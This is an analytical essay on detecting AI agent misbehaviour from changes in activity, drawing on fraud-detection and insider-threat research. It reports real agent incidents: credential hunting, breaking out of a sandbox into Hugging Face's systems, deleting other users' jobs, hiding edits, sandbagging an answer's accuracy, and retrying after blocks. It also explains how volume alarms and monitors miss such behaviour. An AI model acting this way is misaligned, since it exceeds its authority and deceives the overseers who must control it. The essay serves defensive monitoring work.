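# Telling new work from misbehavior when a deployed AI agent's activity changes

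## What a burst of unusual agent activity can mean

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that carries out a task by calling tools to do things like read files, query databases, run commands or send messages. A deployed agent does this on live systems, often with nobody watching each step, so its operator (the person or team responsible for it) relies on records and alarms to learn that something has gone wrong. Changes in the agent's activity trigger many of those alarms. An agent that suddenly reads three hundred times as much data as usual may be leaking it, may be stuck, or may just have a bigger job than it had the day before.

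### Traces, baselines and one strange night

When an agent acts through a tool, it makes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as a customer number or a web address. The agent's trace is the recorded sequence of tool calls and their results in one session. For a customer-support agent, one line of a trace might hold a request for the record of customer 20417, and the next line the name, address and order history that the database returned. Some products record more, such as Claude Code, a coding agent whose transcripts also contain the user's messages and the agent's own prose, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). A bare trace doesn't include the reason for the work. The reason is in the declared intent, which is the request, ticket or signed instruction in which the responsible person or system said what the agent should do.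 The declared intent determines the authorization scope, which is the set of actions and targets that it permits.

A baseline is a description of normal activity against which an operator compares new activity, and an anomaly is a noticeable departure from it. The simplest baseline is one number per agent, say 40 records a day, with an alarm at some multiple of it. The idea is much older than language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) described anomaly detection as treating everything unusual for a computer or user as suspect and worth investigating, which might catch abuses that nobody had thought to write a rule against. The strategy depends on knowing what is normal, and *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that many security teams still struggle to establish this for agents,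 even though agents come first in their spending plans for behavioral security. Part of the difficulty must be that an agent does whatever somebody asks for that day, so it has no settled habits of the kind a payroll clerk has.

In an invented example, a support agent normally reads 40 customer records a day, but one night it makes 12,000 reads. The count is the same in each of the four versions of that night described below.

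| Version | Declared intent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A | A ticket asks it to move 12,400 customers to a new internal system | Reads customer records and writes them to the new system |
| B | Ordinary support work | Rereads the same 40 records, about 300 times each |
| C | No ticket | Reads customer records and sends them to an unknown outside address |
| D | The same migration ticket as in A | Carries out the migration, and also copies 300 of the records to an outside address |

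A burst of unusual activity can be new work (version A), a fault (version B), or exfiltration (version C), which is the transfer of data to a place where it is not permitted to go. Version D is harder to classify because the same trace contains both legitimate work and a leak, and the leak involves only one record in forty.

### Why activity changes

A new task is presumably the most common cause of a spike, followed closely by a change to the agent's own components. If an update makes a database tool return 10 records per call instead of 100, the same export takes ten times as many calls. A new model can also change the figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model matches or exceeds its predecessor, Fable 5, at roughly half the cost per task on agentic coding benchmarks. Cost is not a count of tool calls, but an operator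 who upgraded overnight could see spending fall by half and think the agent was doing half as much work. A prompt rewritten to make the agent check every answer twice could raise spending instead.

A runaway loop is repeated action that uses resources without bringing the task closer to completion. For example, an agent whose search keeps failing may keep searching, and each attempt is reasonable on its own. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection looks for loops as well as tool misuse and rogue behavior (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). Separating loops from other problems is useful because they need different responses. Fixing a loop usually means stopping the job and repairing whatever is failing, whereas a leak may mean revoking credentials and telling customers.

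The remaining causes all involve an agent doing something it should not. Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by its coding agent into four kinds and illustrates some of them with examples from an internal incident log. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's code branch for its own. In overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior, the agent understands the task but goes beyond what it was authorized to do to complete it. One agent hit a login error mid-task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent reads them and does the attacker's task instead of its own.

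The last kind Anthropic describes is a model that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice. The evidence since then is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses stronger wording about an incident in July, when OpenAI models on a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the models were trying to get the solutions to the test they had been given, so this looks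 to me more like extreme overreach than a clear case of an independent goal. Anthropic's September system card describes similar behavior in ordinary use. Where monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards, the model was trying to finish the user's task.

Several of these causes could explain the same trace, which makes it hard for the operator to tell what happened. In version C, the agent may have read an injected instruction or mistaken the outside address for one of the company's own. In version D, it may have made the 300 stray copies because of a sentence a customer typed into a comment field, or because it was trying to help and decided without asking that the migration needed an off-site backup.

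### Unusual and unauthorized

An agent's activity is unusual if it differs from what the agent has done before, and authorized if it falls within what somebody asked for. It can be either, both, or neither. A volume alarm measures only how far activity departs from the agent's past, but people tend to treat its alerts as evidence that the activity was unauthorized.

On most days the support agent reads its 40 records to answer customers, which it is authorized to do. The migration in version A is also authorized, though it is unusual.

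An agent can also do something unauthorized while its activity looks normal, and counting its actions won't reveal it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes an example. An early version of the model was preparing a piece of code for an employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not intended. Coding agents make calls like that all day, so a count of the session's calls would not have singled out the bad one.

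The Hugging Face break-in was both unusual and unauthorized. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Even a burst that large can be overlooked. It averaged about five actions a minute, and OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behavior to discover that its own models were responsible.

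Authorization here means more than a working password. The support agent in version C may hold valid credentials for every record it reads. Anthropic draws the line more tightly still, between an action the user authorized and one merely related to the user's goal; a request to "clean up old branches" did not, on this reading, license an agent to delete branches on the shared server. (Anthropic built an automatic permission check on that distinction, which belongs with the methods for checking actions against requests.)

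Version B doesn't fit the scheme well. Its 12,000 reads are highly unusual, but a support agent is allowed to make each one, and nobody requested or prohibited the repetition. To recognize a loop, the operator has to check whether the work is making progress. The agent's past volume and permissions don't show this.

### What deployed agents have set off

Coding agents are already triggering rules that the security company Sophos wrote to catch intruders. In June 2026, Sophos examined seven days of records from its customers' Windows machines to see which behavioral rules agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex had triggered. *When AI agents look like attackers* groups the hits by tactic, largely following ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and measures them by the number of machines affected. Among the rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2% and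 execution (the running of suspect commands or programs) for 28.8%. Among the rules that only record activity, evasion of defenses accounted for 38.5% and command and control (the traffic by which an attacker steers a compromised machine) for 34.0%.

The rule that produced the largest share of the credential hits blocks programs that decrypt a browser's stored login data. In one case, Claude Code called the browsing skill in GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, and the skill ran a command that decrypted browser credentials so that the agent could automate a browser session. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly benign, but also that the rule fired correctly.

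In another case, Codex tried to install Python by downloading it from python.org, the legitimate source. It used certutil, a Windows utility for handling certificates that attackers often misuse to fetch files, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. A second later, the agent tried again with a different output path. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows utility, and was blocked again. Sophos observes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a dumb script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

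Sophos concludes that some rules need tuning to allow for known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whether a human or an agent starts it. That seems right, partly because activity can be usual for an agent without being authorized. Someone who asks an agent to test a web page has not obviously agreed to let it decrypt stored logins. Blocking the agent at that point requires authorization it may not have, whatever it intended. Exempting agents from the rule because they often trigger it would mean treating common activity as permitted.

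The Sophos data can't show how often such alerts point to something real. They give shares without counts, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate (the share of legitimate cases that a detector flags), and Sophos calls them a first-pass, short signal dump. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) provides a rough figure for precision, the share of flagged cases that are misbehavior. Using data from the security vendor Intezer, it reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% from February to June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. However, "AI-related" is a wide category and may include alerts that no agent set off.

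Sophos started from alarms, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, started from known misbehavior. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own capability evaluations, took 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post), and received 2 anonymously from companies. It scores each incident on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, meaning the steps the agent took to avoid detection. Twenty-five of the incidents involve both.

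This collection doesn't show how common each kind of incident is. METR chose the 18 for interest from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Anthropic's large share of the public portion may reflect who publishes more than whose agents misbehave. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misalignment, and it warns that companies may have missed or not reported much worse incidents. It also collected only deliberate acts, which excludes loops and honest mistakes.

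METR's two scores do not measure changes in activity volume, so we can only guess from the descriptions how many of the 44 incidents would have produced one. Thirteen come from the Mythos Preview system card, where many of the episodes Anthropic describes involve only one or a few actions. When asked to end one evaluation job, the model ended similar jobs belonging to every user. It also edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the version history. In another case, it obtained an exact answer through a prohibited method and reasoned that its submission should not look too accurate, which need not have added any tool calls. Some episodes would have involved more activity, such as searching the memory of running processes for credentials, or the multi-step exploit that got the model from a sealed test machine to the open internet. Judging by these accounts, a volume counter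 would probably have missed most of what happened. However, METR notes that no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, and that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if somebody had applied it.

### Why size cannot settle the matter

So a volume alarm misses small misbehavior. It might still be a good guide to the large kind, and whether it is depends on how rare large misbehavior is. Bayes' rule gives the relation. Write M for misbehavior and A for an alarm. In odds form the rule is:

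P(M | A) / P(not M | A) = [P(M) / P(not M)] × [P(A | M) / P(A | not M)]

The left side is the odds that a session that set off the alarm involves misbehavior. The first factor on the right is the odds of misbehavior before the alarm, known as the base rate when stated as a share of all cases. The other factor, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often the alarm sounds for misbehavior than for legitimate activity.

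Axelsson illustrates the consequence with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The odds of having the disease are 1 to 9,999 before the test. A positive result multiplies them by 99, to about 1 to 101, so the patient has roughly a 1% chance of being ill. People who hear "99% accurate" usually guess far higher because they neglect the starting odds, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

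Axelsson then applied the argument to a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A record then has a 2 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two in three alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, which would be an excellent score on most tests, only about 2% are genuine. The detection rate matters much less. Cutting it from 100% to 70% at the stricter false alarm rate lowers the genuine share only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He also doubted that staff would tolerate a detector if half its alarms were false, since studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have lost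 faith in it.

His numbers were assumptions, and he acknowledged their weak points. The unit of counting matters because an impostor who works under a stolen identity for weeks leaves far more than ten records, which gives a detector more evidence. For agents the natural unit is often the session, so this invented example counts sessions. Suppose that out of 100,000 sessions, 2,000 are legitimate bulk jobs like version A, 5 are bulk misbehavior like version C, and the other 97,995 are small. A volume alarm flags every bulk session and no others.

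The detector's miss rate, the share of misbehavior it lets through, is zero for bulk misbehavior, and its false positive rate is 2,000 in 99,995, or 2%. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 50, which means an alert multiplies the odds of misbehavior by about 50. Those odds were only 5 to 99,995 before the alert, so they rise to about 5 to 2,000. The precision, the share of alerts that are real cases, is therefore 5 in 2,005, or 0.25%. An operator who opened alerts at random would open about 400 on average for each real case.

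Measured rates are not obviously higher than the assumed five in 100,000. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model), and unauthorized data transfers in less than 0.0002%. For Mythos 5.1, the later system card again reports a rate below 0.01% for the cases of circumvention it found. These rates include only what the monitoring caught. A long session also contains many completions, so the share of sessions with something wrong could be much larger.

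The same detector can look useful or useless depending on the base rate. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, tested a language model as a judge of other agents' behavior. The judge caught 95.4% of the misbehavior and flagged 5.6% of the legitimate cases. Its precision was about 60% on a test set where 8.1% of cases were rogue, compared with roughly 9% for a set of pattern-matching rules. On the invented 100,000 sessions, five of them bad, the same judge's precision would fall below 0.1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict misbehavior before it happens, uses a similar base rate of 8%. That figure comes from the share of user requests that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

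The volume alarm is useful as a first filter. It cut 100,000 sessions to 2,005 while keeping all five cases of misbehavior, and its low precision is tolerable if a quick check can clear most alerts. But volume can't help the operator separate the remaining thefts from migrations. Raising the threshold from 1,000 reads to 10,000 discards small migrations and small thefts together. Versions A and C both show 12,000 reads, and if thefts come in the same sizes as migrations, the likelihood ratio of any particular size among bulk sessions is 1, so the odds of misbehavior stay at 1 to 400. Bringing those odds to even requires other evidence that is 400 times likelier under misbehavior than under legitimate work.

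Version D shows how the review after an alarm can go wrong. The reviewer looks for an explanation and finds a genuine ticket for 12,400 customers, which explains all 12,000 reads. It doesn't explain the 300 copies that left the company, and a reviewer who closes the alert at this point will miss them.

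## What fraud detection shows about volume and purpose

Card issuers have worked for decades on a problem like the one raised by the support agent's unusual night. When a customer spends five times the usual amount in a week, a thief may have the card, or the customer may be furnishing a flat. Volume is a better clue for cards than for agents. As Bolton and Hand explain in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002), someone with a stolen card typically tries to spend as much as possible before the bank stops it. An agent that leaks records has no such reason to hurry if nobody is watching.

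Bolton and Hand think that statistics alone can seldom establish fraud, even for cards. A detector produces a suspicion score, which investigators use to decide where to look first. The base-rate problem applies here too, since honest records far outnumber fraudulent ones.

### Signs other than the amount

Some of the evidence Bolton and Hand describe comes from the customer's own habits. Cumulative spending on a card tends to rise in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump or change of slope is worth investigating. Some people keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so the wrong kind of purchase on either card can raise an alarm whatever it costs.

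Other evidence depends on why the customer has the card. First-time cardholders usually start cautiously, whereas people who move a balance from another card do not, so a burst of spending on a new account is more suspicious from a first-time cardholder. A sudden run of purchases of jewelry or small electrical goods is also suspicious because a thief can easily resell them.

Telephone companies deal with two kinds of fraud that roughly match versions C and D of the support agent's night. In subscription fraud, someone opens an account without intending to pay, often under a false identity, and every call on it is fraudulent. In superimposed fraud, a criminal makes calls on an honest customer's account, so the fraudulent calls are mixed with the customer's own. Billing generally exposes subscription fraud eventually, but superimposed fraud can go unnoticed for a long time.

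### Comparing an account with its peers

An account's own history is a poor guide at Christmas. Many people spend more in December, so a system that compares customers only with their own past may flag a lot of honest shoppers in the same week. Hand (2007), in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud*, uses this example to motivate peer group analysis, which compares an account with other accounts that used to behave like it. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, give the procedure:

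1. Card transactions happen at irregular times, so the system first summarizes each account over fixed windows of several days. A summary has three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions, and the entropy of the merchant categories. The entropy is zero if all the purchases were at one kind of merchant, and it rises as they spread across more kinds.
2. The system divides a training period into eight windows, which gives 24 numbers for each account, and rescales them so that no window dominates. The account's peers are the 100 active accounts whose numbers are closest to its own.
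3. Each midnight, the system summarizes the past seven days for the account and for its peers. It doesn't test an account that made no transactions that day.
4. The system measures the distance between the account and its peers, and flags the account if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance in the last step is the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(y − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − μ)]

Here y is the account's latest summary and μ is the average summary of its peers. C is the peers' covariance matrix, which records how much each of the three numbers varies among the peers and how the numbers vary together. Dividing by C makes a gap between y and μ count for more when the peers differ little. With only one number, d would be the gap divided by the peers' standard deviation.

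In an invented example, a customer who normally spends £200 a week, with a standard deviation of £50, spends £600 in the week before Christmas. That is 8 standard deviations above the customer's own average. But the customer's peers, who also used to spend about £200, now average £560, with a standard deviation of £80. The customer is only half a standard deviation above them, so the system raises no alarm. If the customer spent £600 in February, when the peers were back to an average of £200 and a standard deviation of £50, the customer would be 8 standard deviations above them.

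Undetected fraud among the peer accounts can distort the comparison. If thieves are using some of the peers' cards, the range of spending that looks normal widens, and fraud on the target account can fall within it. Weston and colleagues therefore keep only the 75% of peers that are closest to their own peer groups that day.

Weston and colleagues tested the method on four months of real data from about 4,000 accounts, each with more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months. About 6% suffered fraud in the final month. As a control, they ran the same calculation with every other account as the peer group, which finds customers who are unusual for the whole population. They concluded that peer groups could catch frauds that did not stand out from the whole population. They present the results as curves without stating detection rates, so the size of the advantage is hard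 to judge. Choosing busy accounts probably helped the method, since an account with few transactions gives it little to match. They acknowledge that some accounts have no peers that follow them closely enough for the method to work.

Comparing a customer with a peer group prevents a false alarm only when many customers change their spending at the same time, as they do at Christmas. A customer paying for a wedding still looks unusual, because the peers are not getting married that week. The support agent's migration in version A is more like the wedding, because its peers are not making the same change. The comparison also can't show that a particular purchase was honest, so a thief who spends a normal December amount on normal December goods will pass.

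### Adding up transactions

Another approach is to describe the account's recent activity in more detail. Six £80 purchases at electronics shops in one afternoon may suggest fraud, even if one such purchase would not. Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues describe a standard way to do this in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (2016), and credit it to Christopher Whitrow and colleagues. For each new transaction, the system collects the same customer's transactions from the past 24, 60 or 168 hours. It groups them by features such as merchant type or country, then counts the transactions and adds up the amounts in each group. A classifier receives these counts and sums along with the details of the new transaction.

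Hand describes a test of this idea by Whitrow on 175 million transactions from August to November 2005. They came from 16.8 million accounts, of which 5,946 had fraud at shop terminals. Whitrow compared seven kinds of classifier on single transactions and on totals over one, three and seven days. Totals are slower to reflect a new purchase but can be more accurate. They improve detection in many cases but not all, and the length of the window has a large effect. They seem to work especially well with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

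Correa Bahnsen and colleagues refined this in two ways. They combined conditions, for example by counting only purchases of the same type in the same country, and they learned the hours at which each customer usually shops. An ordinary average doesn't work for times of day, because it puts the average of 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. at noon rather than midnight. They used the von Mises distribution, which treats time as a position on a circle. On data from a large European card processor, the time features increased savings by 13% on average. They measured savings as the value of the fraud caught, minus the cost of handling alerts, as a share of the total value of the fraud.

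Cardholder profiles of this kind became a normal part of fraud detection. *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020) reports that the tree-based models common in modern systems rely heavily on them, although the profiles take effort to refine and run in production.

### Checking the BBVA result

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) tested how much a card's history helps predict fraud. The Spanish bank BBVA gave them data on about 904 million transactions from 7.1 million cards over roughly three years. Their software automatically generated features from each card's past, such as its average purchase, the number of countries the customer had used it in and the usual time between transactions. They trained one random forest with these features and another with only the current transaction's details, then compared both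 with the bank's existing system on 1.852 million unseen transactions.

They first set a threshold to catch at least 89% of the frauds. Later they multiplied each transaction's estimated fraud probability by its amount before applying a threshold, so that large transactions got more attention.

| System | False alarms | Missed frauds | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
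| Current transaction only, first threshold | 162,302 | 5,061 | €915,129 |
| With card history, first threshold | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| Current transaction only, weighted by amount | 214,705 | 4,607 | €877,447 |
| With card history, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The main result is a 54% cut in false alarms, from 289,124 to 133,254. The reported saving of about €190,000 checks out. At the first threshold, the new model raised only 53,592 false alarms but cost the bank more than the system it was meant to replace. The frauds it missed averaged about €122, compared with €26 for those the existing system missed. Wedge and colleagues counted the full value of each missed fraud but only lost card fees, about one euro, for each false alarm. Including investigators' time or customers' annoyance would raise the cost of each false alarm.

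The comparison with BBVA's system doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the researchers didn't know exactly how that system worked. Their two random forests provide a cleaner test. Adding history cut false alarms by 67% at the first threshold and by 38% when the researchers weighted transactions by amount. Even with features up to 35 days old, the model saved about €123,000.

The paper's figure for fraud, under 0.002% of transactions, is wrong. Its own count of 122,913 frauds among 904 million transactions gives about 0.014%. In the test set, about 2.3% of transactions were fraudulent, roughly 170 times the share in the full data, because the set included only cards with at least one fraudulent transaction.

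At the threshold weighted by amount, precision on the test set was about 22%. If the same error rates held across all 904 million transactions, precision would be about 0.16%, or one fraud in roughly 600 alerts. The rates might well be better on ordinary cards, but the study didn't test that. It gives much stronger evidence that history helps than it does about how many alerts would be real in a bank's daily use.

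### Asking what an account is for

Card systems infer a customer's purpose from behavior, whereas anti-money-laundering rules require banks to find out about it. In the United States, a bank must understand the nature and purpose of a customer relationship, use this to build a risk profile and watch for suspicious transactions. If a café tells its bank to expect £3,000 a week in cash takings and then receives £40,000 from abroad, the bank has a reason to investigate. The same transfer to an import company might be routine. The café's profile is a kind of context-conditioned baseline, a description of what is normal for a given task, role, requester and time.

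Rules based on volume alone have worked badly against money laundering. Bolton and Hand recount that a 1970 US law required banks to report every currency transaction over $10,000. By 1994 banks were filing more than 10 million reports a year, and they marked only about 0.5% of such reports as suspicious. Launderers also learned to split large sums into deposits just under the limit. Each deposit looks ordinary on its own, so investigators have to look for the pattern. A large deposit may also be innocent, but it is harder to explain if the customer withdraws it immediately.

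A stated purpose helps with such judgments, but the customer supplies it. Launderers set up shell businesses and write false invoices, and a shell business can declare a large expected turnover when it opens an account, so the laundered money matches the bank's baseline. To get much protection from the profile, the bank needs evidence that the customer did not write, such as tax records or a visit to the premises.

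Europol, the European Union's police agency, reported in 2017 that authorities investigated only about a tenth of suspicious transaction reports further. That figure covers reports of every kind, and it also reflects a shortage of investigators and regulators' practice of punishing banks for reporting too little, so it doesn't measure how well expected-use profiles work. A report that nobody follows up may still have been correct, but banks often can't find out because it can take years to establish that a particular transfer was part of a laundering scheme.

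### Asking what a payment is for

British banks also ask customers what a payment is for, to prevent authorized push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money. Checking the customer's identity doesn't help, because the victim uses their usual phone, enters the right password and wants to make the transfer. The banking app offers a list of purposes, such as buying goods, investing or paying a relative, and shows a warning that fits the answer.

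Criminals respond by coaching their victims. A caller pretending to be from the bank's security team might tell the victim to choose "family" and ignore the warning. Complaints to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service include such cases. How often coaching happens is hard to measure, because a payment made with a successful lie looks ordinary in the bank's records until somebody complains. For the same reason, a bank can't judge its warnings only by how many customers choose a risky purpose and then abandon the payment.

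Even a false answer about a payment's purpose can be useful if the bank can compare it with other information. If a customer marks a payment "family" but the money is going to a cryptocurrency exchange, the bank has good reason to call the customer. Asking about purpose helps much less when the criminal has also arranged a plausible recipient. An agent can also be given a false purpose, for example in a convincing but fraudulent ticket, which is one reason to check the ticket's source as well as its content.

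### Signed instructions for shopping agents

The payments industry is now applying the idea to AI agents that buy things. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's instructions in cryptographically signed digital documents called mandates. If the user is present, the user signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs one in advance that sets conditions such as the type of product, a maximum price and a deadline. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also provides a signed record of what a cardholder has authorized an agent to buy.

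Suppose the mandate allows the agent to buy running shoes in size 10 for at most $120 by Friday. A valid signature proves that somebody with the user's key approved this text and that nobody has changed it since. Software can then reject a $150 pair or a purchase on Saturday. In a dispute, the bank can compare the order with the instruction instead of relying on what the user and the merchant remember. This improves on card fraud systems, which usually have to guess what the customer wanted.

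A signature doesn't prove that the user understood the mandate or wrote it freely. A scam victim who would choose "family" from a list could just as easily sign a mandate. A signature also can't resolve anything the mandate doesn't specify. Buying a $119 pair from a shop that never delivers may satisfy every written condition, even if the agent chose that shop because of a prompt injection on a web page.

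The signature also doesn't cover what else the agent did along the way, such as sending the user's address to a stranger. If the migration ticket in version D were signed, the operator would know that the request was genuine and which destination system it named, but would still have to compare every copy's destination with the ticket to find the 300 that went elsewhere.

### Where the comparison breaks down

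Fraud teams learn from their mistakes because cardholders can dispute purchases they don't recognize, and the bank may then reverse the payment through a chargeback. Hand explains that the bank quickly learns the truth about the transactions it flags, but usually hears about a missed fraud only after the customer reads a statement. The resulting labels are imperfect because some customers overlook fraud, and others make a purchase and then claim that somebody stole the card. But banks have many labels. Wedge and colleagues could match 111,897 frauds to individual transactions.

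Agent operators usually have nothing similar. The support agent's 12,000 customers don't get a list of who read their records, so none of them write in to dispute the reads in version C. The 44 incidents in METR's catalogue are far too few to train a classifier like BBVA's. If an operator labels past sessions as honest because nobody complained, the detector may learn to accept leaks that nobody found.

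Banks also have millions of customers who use cards in similar ways and mostly act independently of one another. A company may have only one support agent, with no peers to compare it with. If it runs a thousand copies, they may share a model and a prompt, so one bad update can change them all overnight. Peer group analysis would miss that fault because all the copies would change together, just as it ignores a rise in spending that customers share at Christmas.

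Even a low error rate per action can produce false alarms in many sessions, because agents can take many actions in one session. Hand criticizes a well-known credit organization for flagging an account whenever at least one of its transactions looks fraudulent, since any account will eventually be flagged if the bank examines enough transactions. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in about 63% of harmless sessions with 100 calls. In version A's migration, with at least 12,000 calls, a false alarm would be practically certain.

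## What insider-threat programs show about authorized access and intent

Security staff call an employee who steals company records a malicious insider. Unlike a card thief, who has no right to use the card, this employee often has permission to open the records. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) collects more than a dozen definitions of insiders and insider threats, most of which involve a trusted person's legitimate access or its misuse.

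The support agent in version C is in a similar position because its ordinary work requires access to customer records. Stricter permissions reduce the risk, but even correct access controls don't stop a rogue employee who legitimately needs the information, as Caputo, Maloof and Stephens explain in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets*.

In 2005 the FBI arrested one of its intelligence analysts, Leandro Aragoncillo. According to the criminal complaint, he had run many searches about the Philippines and printed or downloaded 101 classified documents on the subject. An analyst could easily read that many documents for legitimate work, but the Philippines were outside his assignments. If a supervisor had moved him to a team that covered the Philippines, the same searches would have been part of his job.

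### Activity outside an employee's duties

*elicit* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) uses Aragoncillo's case to introduce a research system of the same name. ELICIT is designed to detect people who stay within their permissions but go beyond their need to know, meaning the information their duties require. The researchers recorded network traffic inside a large organization for 284 days and converted it into records of 91 million events, such as reading a file, running a search or printing. They added each employee's job title, department, projects and office floor, and used e-mail traffic to work out who dealt with whom.

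ELICIT has 76 detectors. Some measure volume, such as the number of documents a person browses in 15 minutes compared with that person's past. Others depend on context, including one that builds a network of each employee's contacts from departments, projects and e-mail, and raises an alert if the employee retrieves too many documents from the folders of people outside that network.

Another detector flags printing on a different floor, since a thief may not want colleagues to see the pages. Over six weeks, about 95% of 34,279 documents went to a printer on the user's own floor. But of the 25 documents that went to printers four floors up, 22 came from five people in one department. Maloof and Stephens think these people may have been using a lab, but their printing would look suspicious to an analyst who didn't know about it.

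A Bayesian network combines the results into a threat score. Three experts estimated how likely malicious and honest employees are to do each suspicious thing, such as searching for the word "proprietary". Each alert then raises or lowers the odds of malice, as in the earlier calculation for a volume alarm. Among malicious employees, and among honest ones, the network treats the activities as independent of one another.

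For the test, a red team (colleagues who play the attacker) acted out five scenarios based on real cases, including a system administrator who collects financial reports. They used their own accounts on the live network and chose their own methods, and the researchers learned the details only after the evaluation. The team carried out eight attacks, but traffic from two of them bypassed the sensors because of a wrong proxy setting. In the other six, ELICIT flagged the attackers on 16 of the 19 days they were active. It also flagged an average of 23 other people a day out of 1,548, a false positive rate of 1.5%.

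On a day when ELICIT caught an attacker, only about one flag in 24 was correct, and on a day with no attacker every flag would be false. Maloof and Stephens consider this many false alarms tolerable because a missed spy can do so much harm, and because analysts could quickly clear most people by looking at their history and job. Twenty-three people a day is also few enough to check.

Administrative staff in non-technical roles made up 10% of users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms, nearly six times the rate for everyone else. Their work involves a lot of activity across departmental boundaries, which is much of what ELICIT is designed to detect. The independence assumption may have made this worse. An assistant who handles paperwork for six departments may browse widely, run unusual searches and print on other floors, all for the same innocent reason, but the network counts each of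 these as separate evidence.

Maloof and Stephens also checked whether their system, ELICIT, was just finding busy people. Among users above the alert threshold, the number of events had almost no correlation with the threat score (0.026 in one month and −0.023 in the other). But that calculation leaves out everyone below the threshold, so it can't show whether high activity helped push people over it. It probably did, because all the attackers ELICIT caught were unusually active, and detectors for heavy searching and browsing were among those that fired.

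One attack went undetected on both days it took place. An employee gathered aviation software from an internal repository, and nobody had written a detector for that server because the researchers had focused on documents.

The red team played only thieves, so the study doesn't show how well ELICIT recognizes an honest change of duties. Maloof and Stephens mention that a task force formed during a crisis might search, browse and print at odd hours. An up-to-date project list might explain this activity, but they don't report how many of the 23 daily false alarms came from people with new assignments.

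### Planted thefts in real company data

A larger project, PRODIGAL, used monitoring software on the computers of about 5,500 employees at an unnamed company. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (2013), Senator, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed two months of this data, with about 5.5 million recorded actions a day. A red team led by Carnegie Mellon's CERT Division, which studies real insider cases, added artificial misuse to the records of real employees. In the main scenario, three colleagues planned over email and instant messages to steal their employer's intellectual property and start a rival company.

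The researchers ran 484 experiments with different detectors and settings. In many of them, the detector scored each user-day, meaning one person's activity on one day. The table compares two detectors on the October data, which contained 44 planted user-days.

| Detector | AUC | Planted days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General anomaly detector | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
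| Detector for a leader who steals with accomplices | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. In a set of about 126,500 user-days, from 5,500 people working 23 days, a detector with an AUC of 0.979 could rank a typical planted day above 97.9% of the good days and still place about 2,700 good days above it. An analyst with time to review only 50 user-days would have done better with the detector with the much lower AUC.

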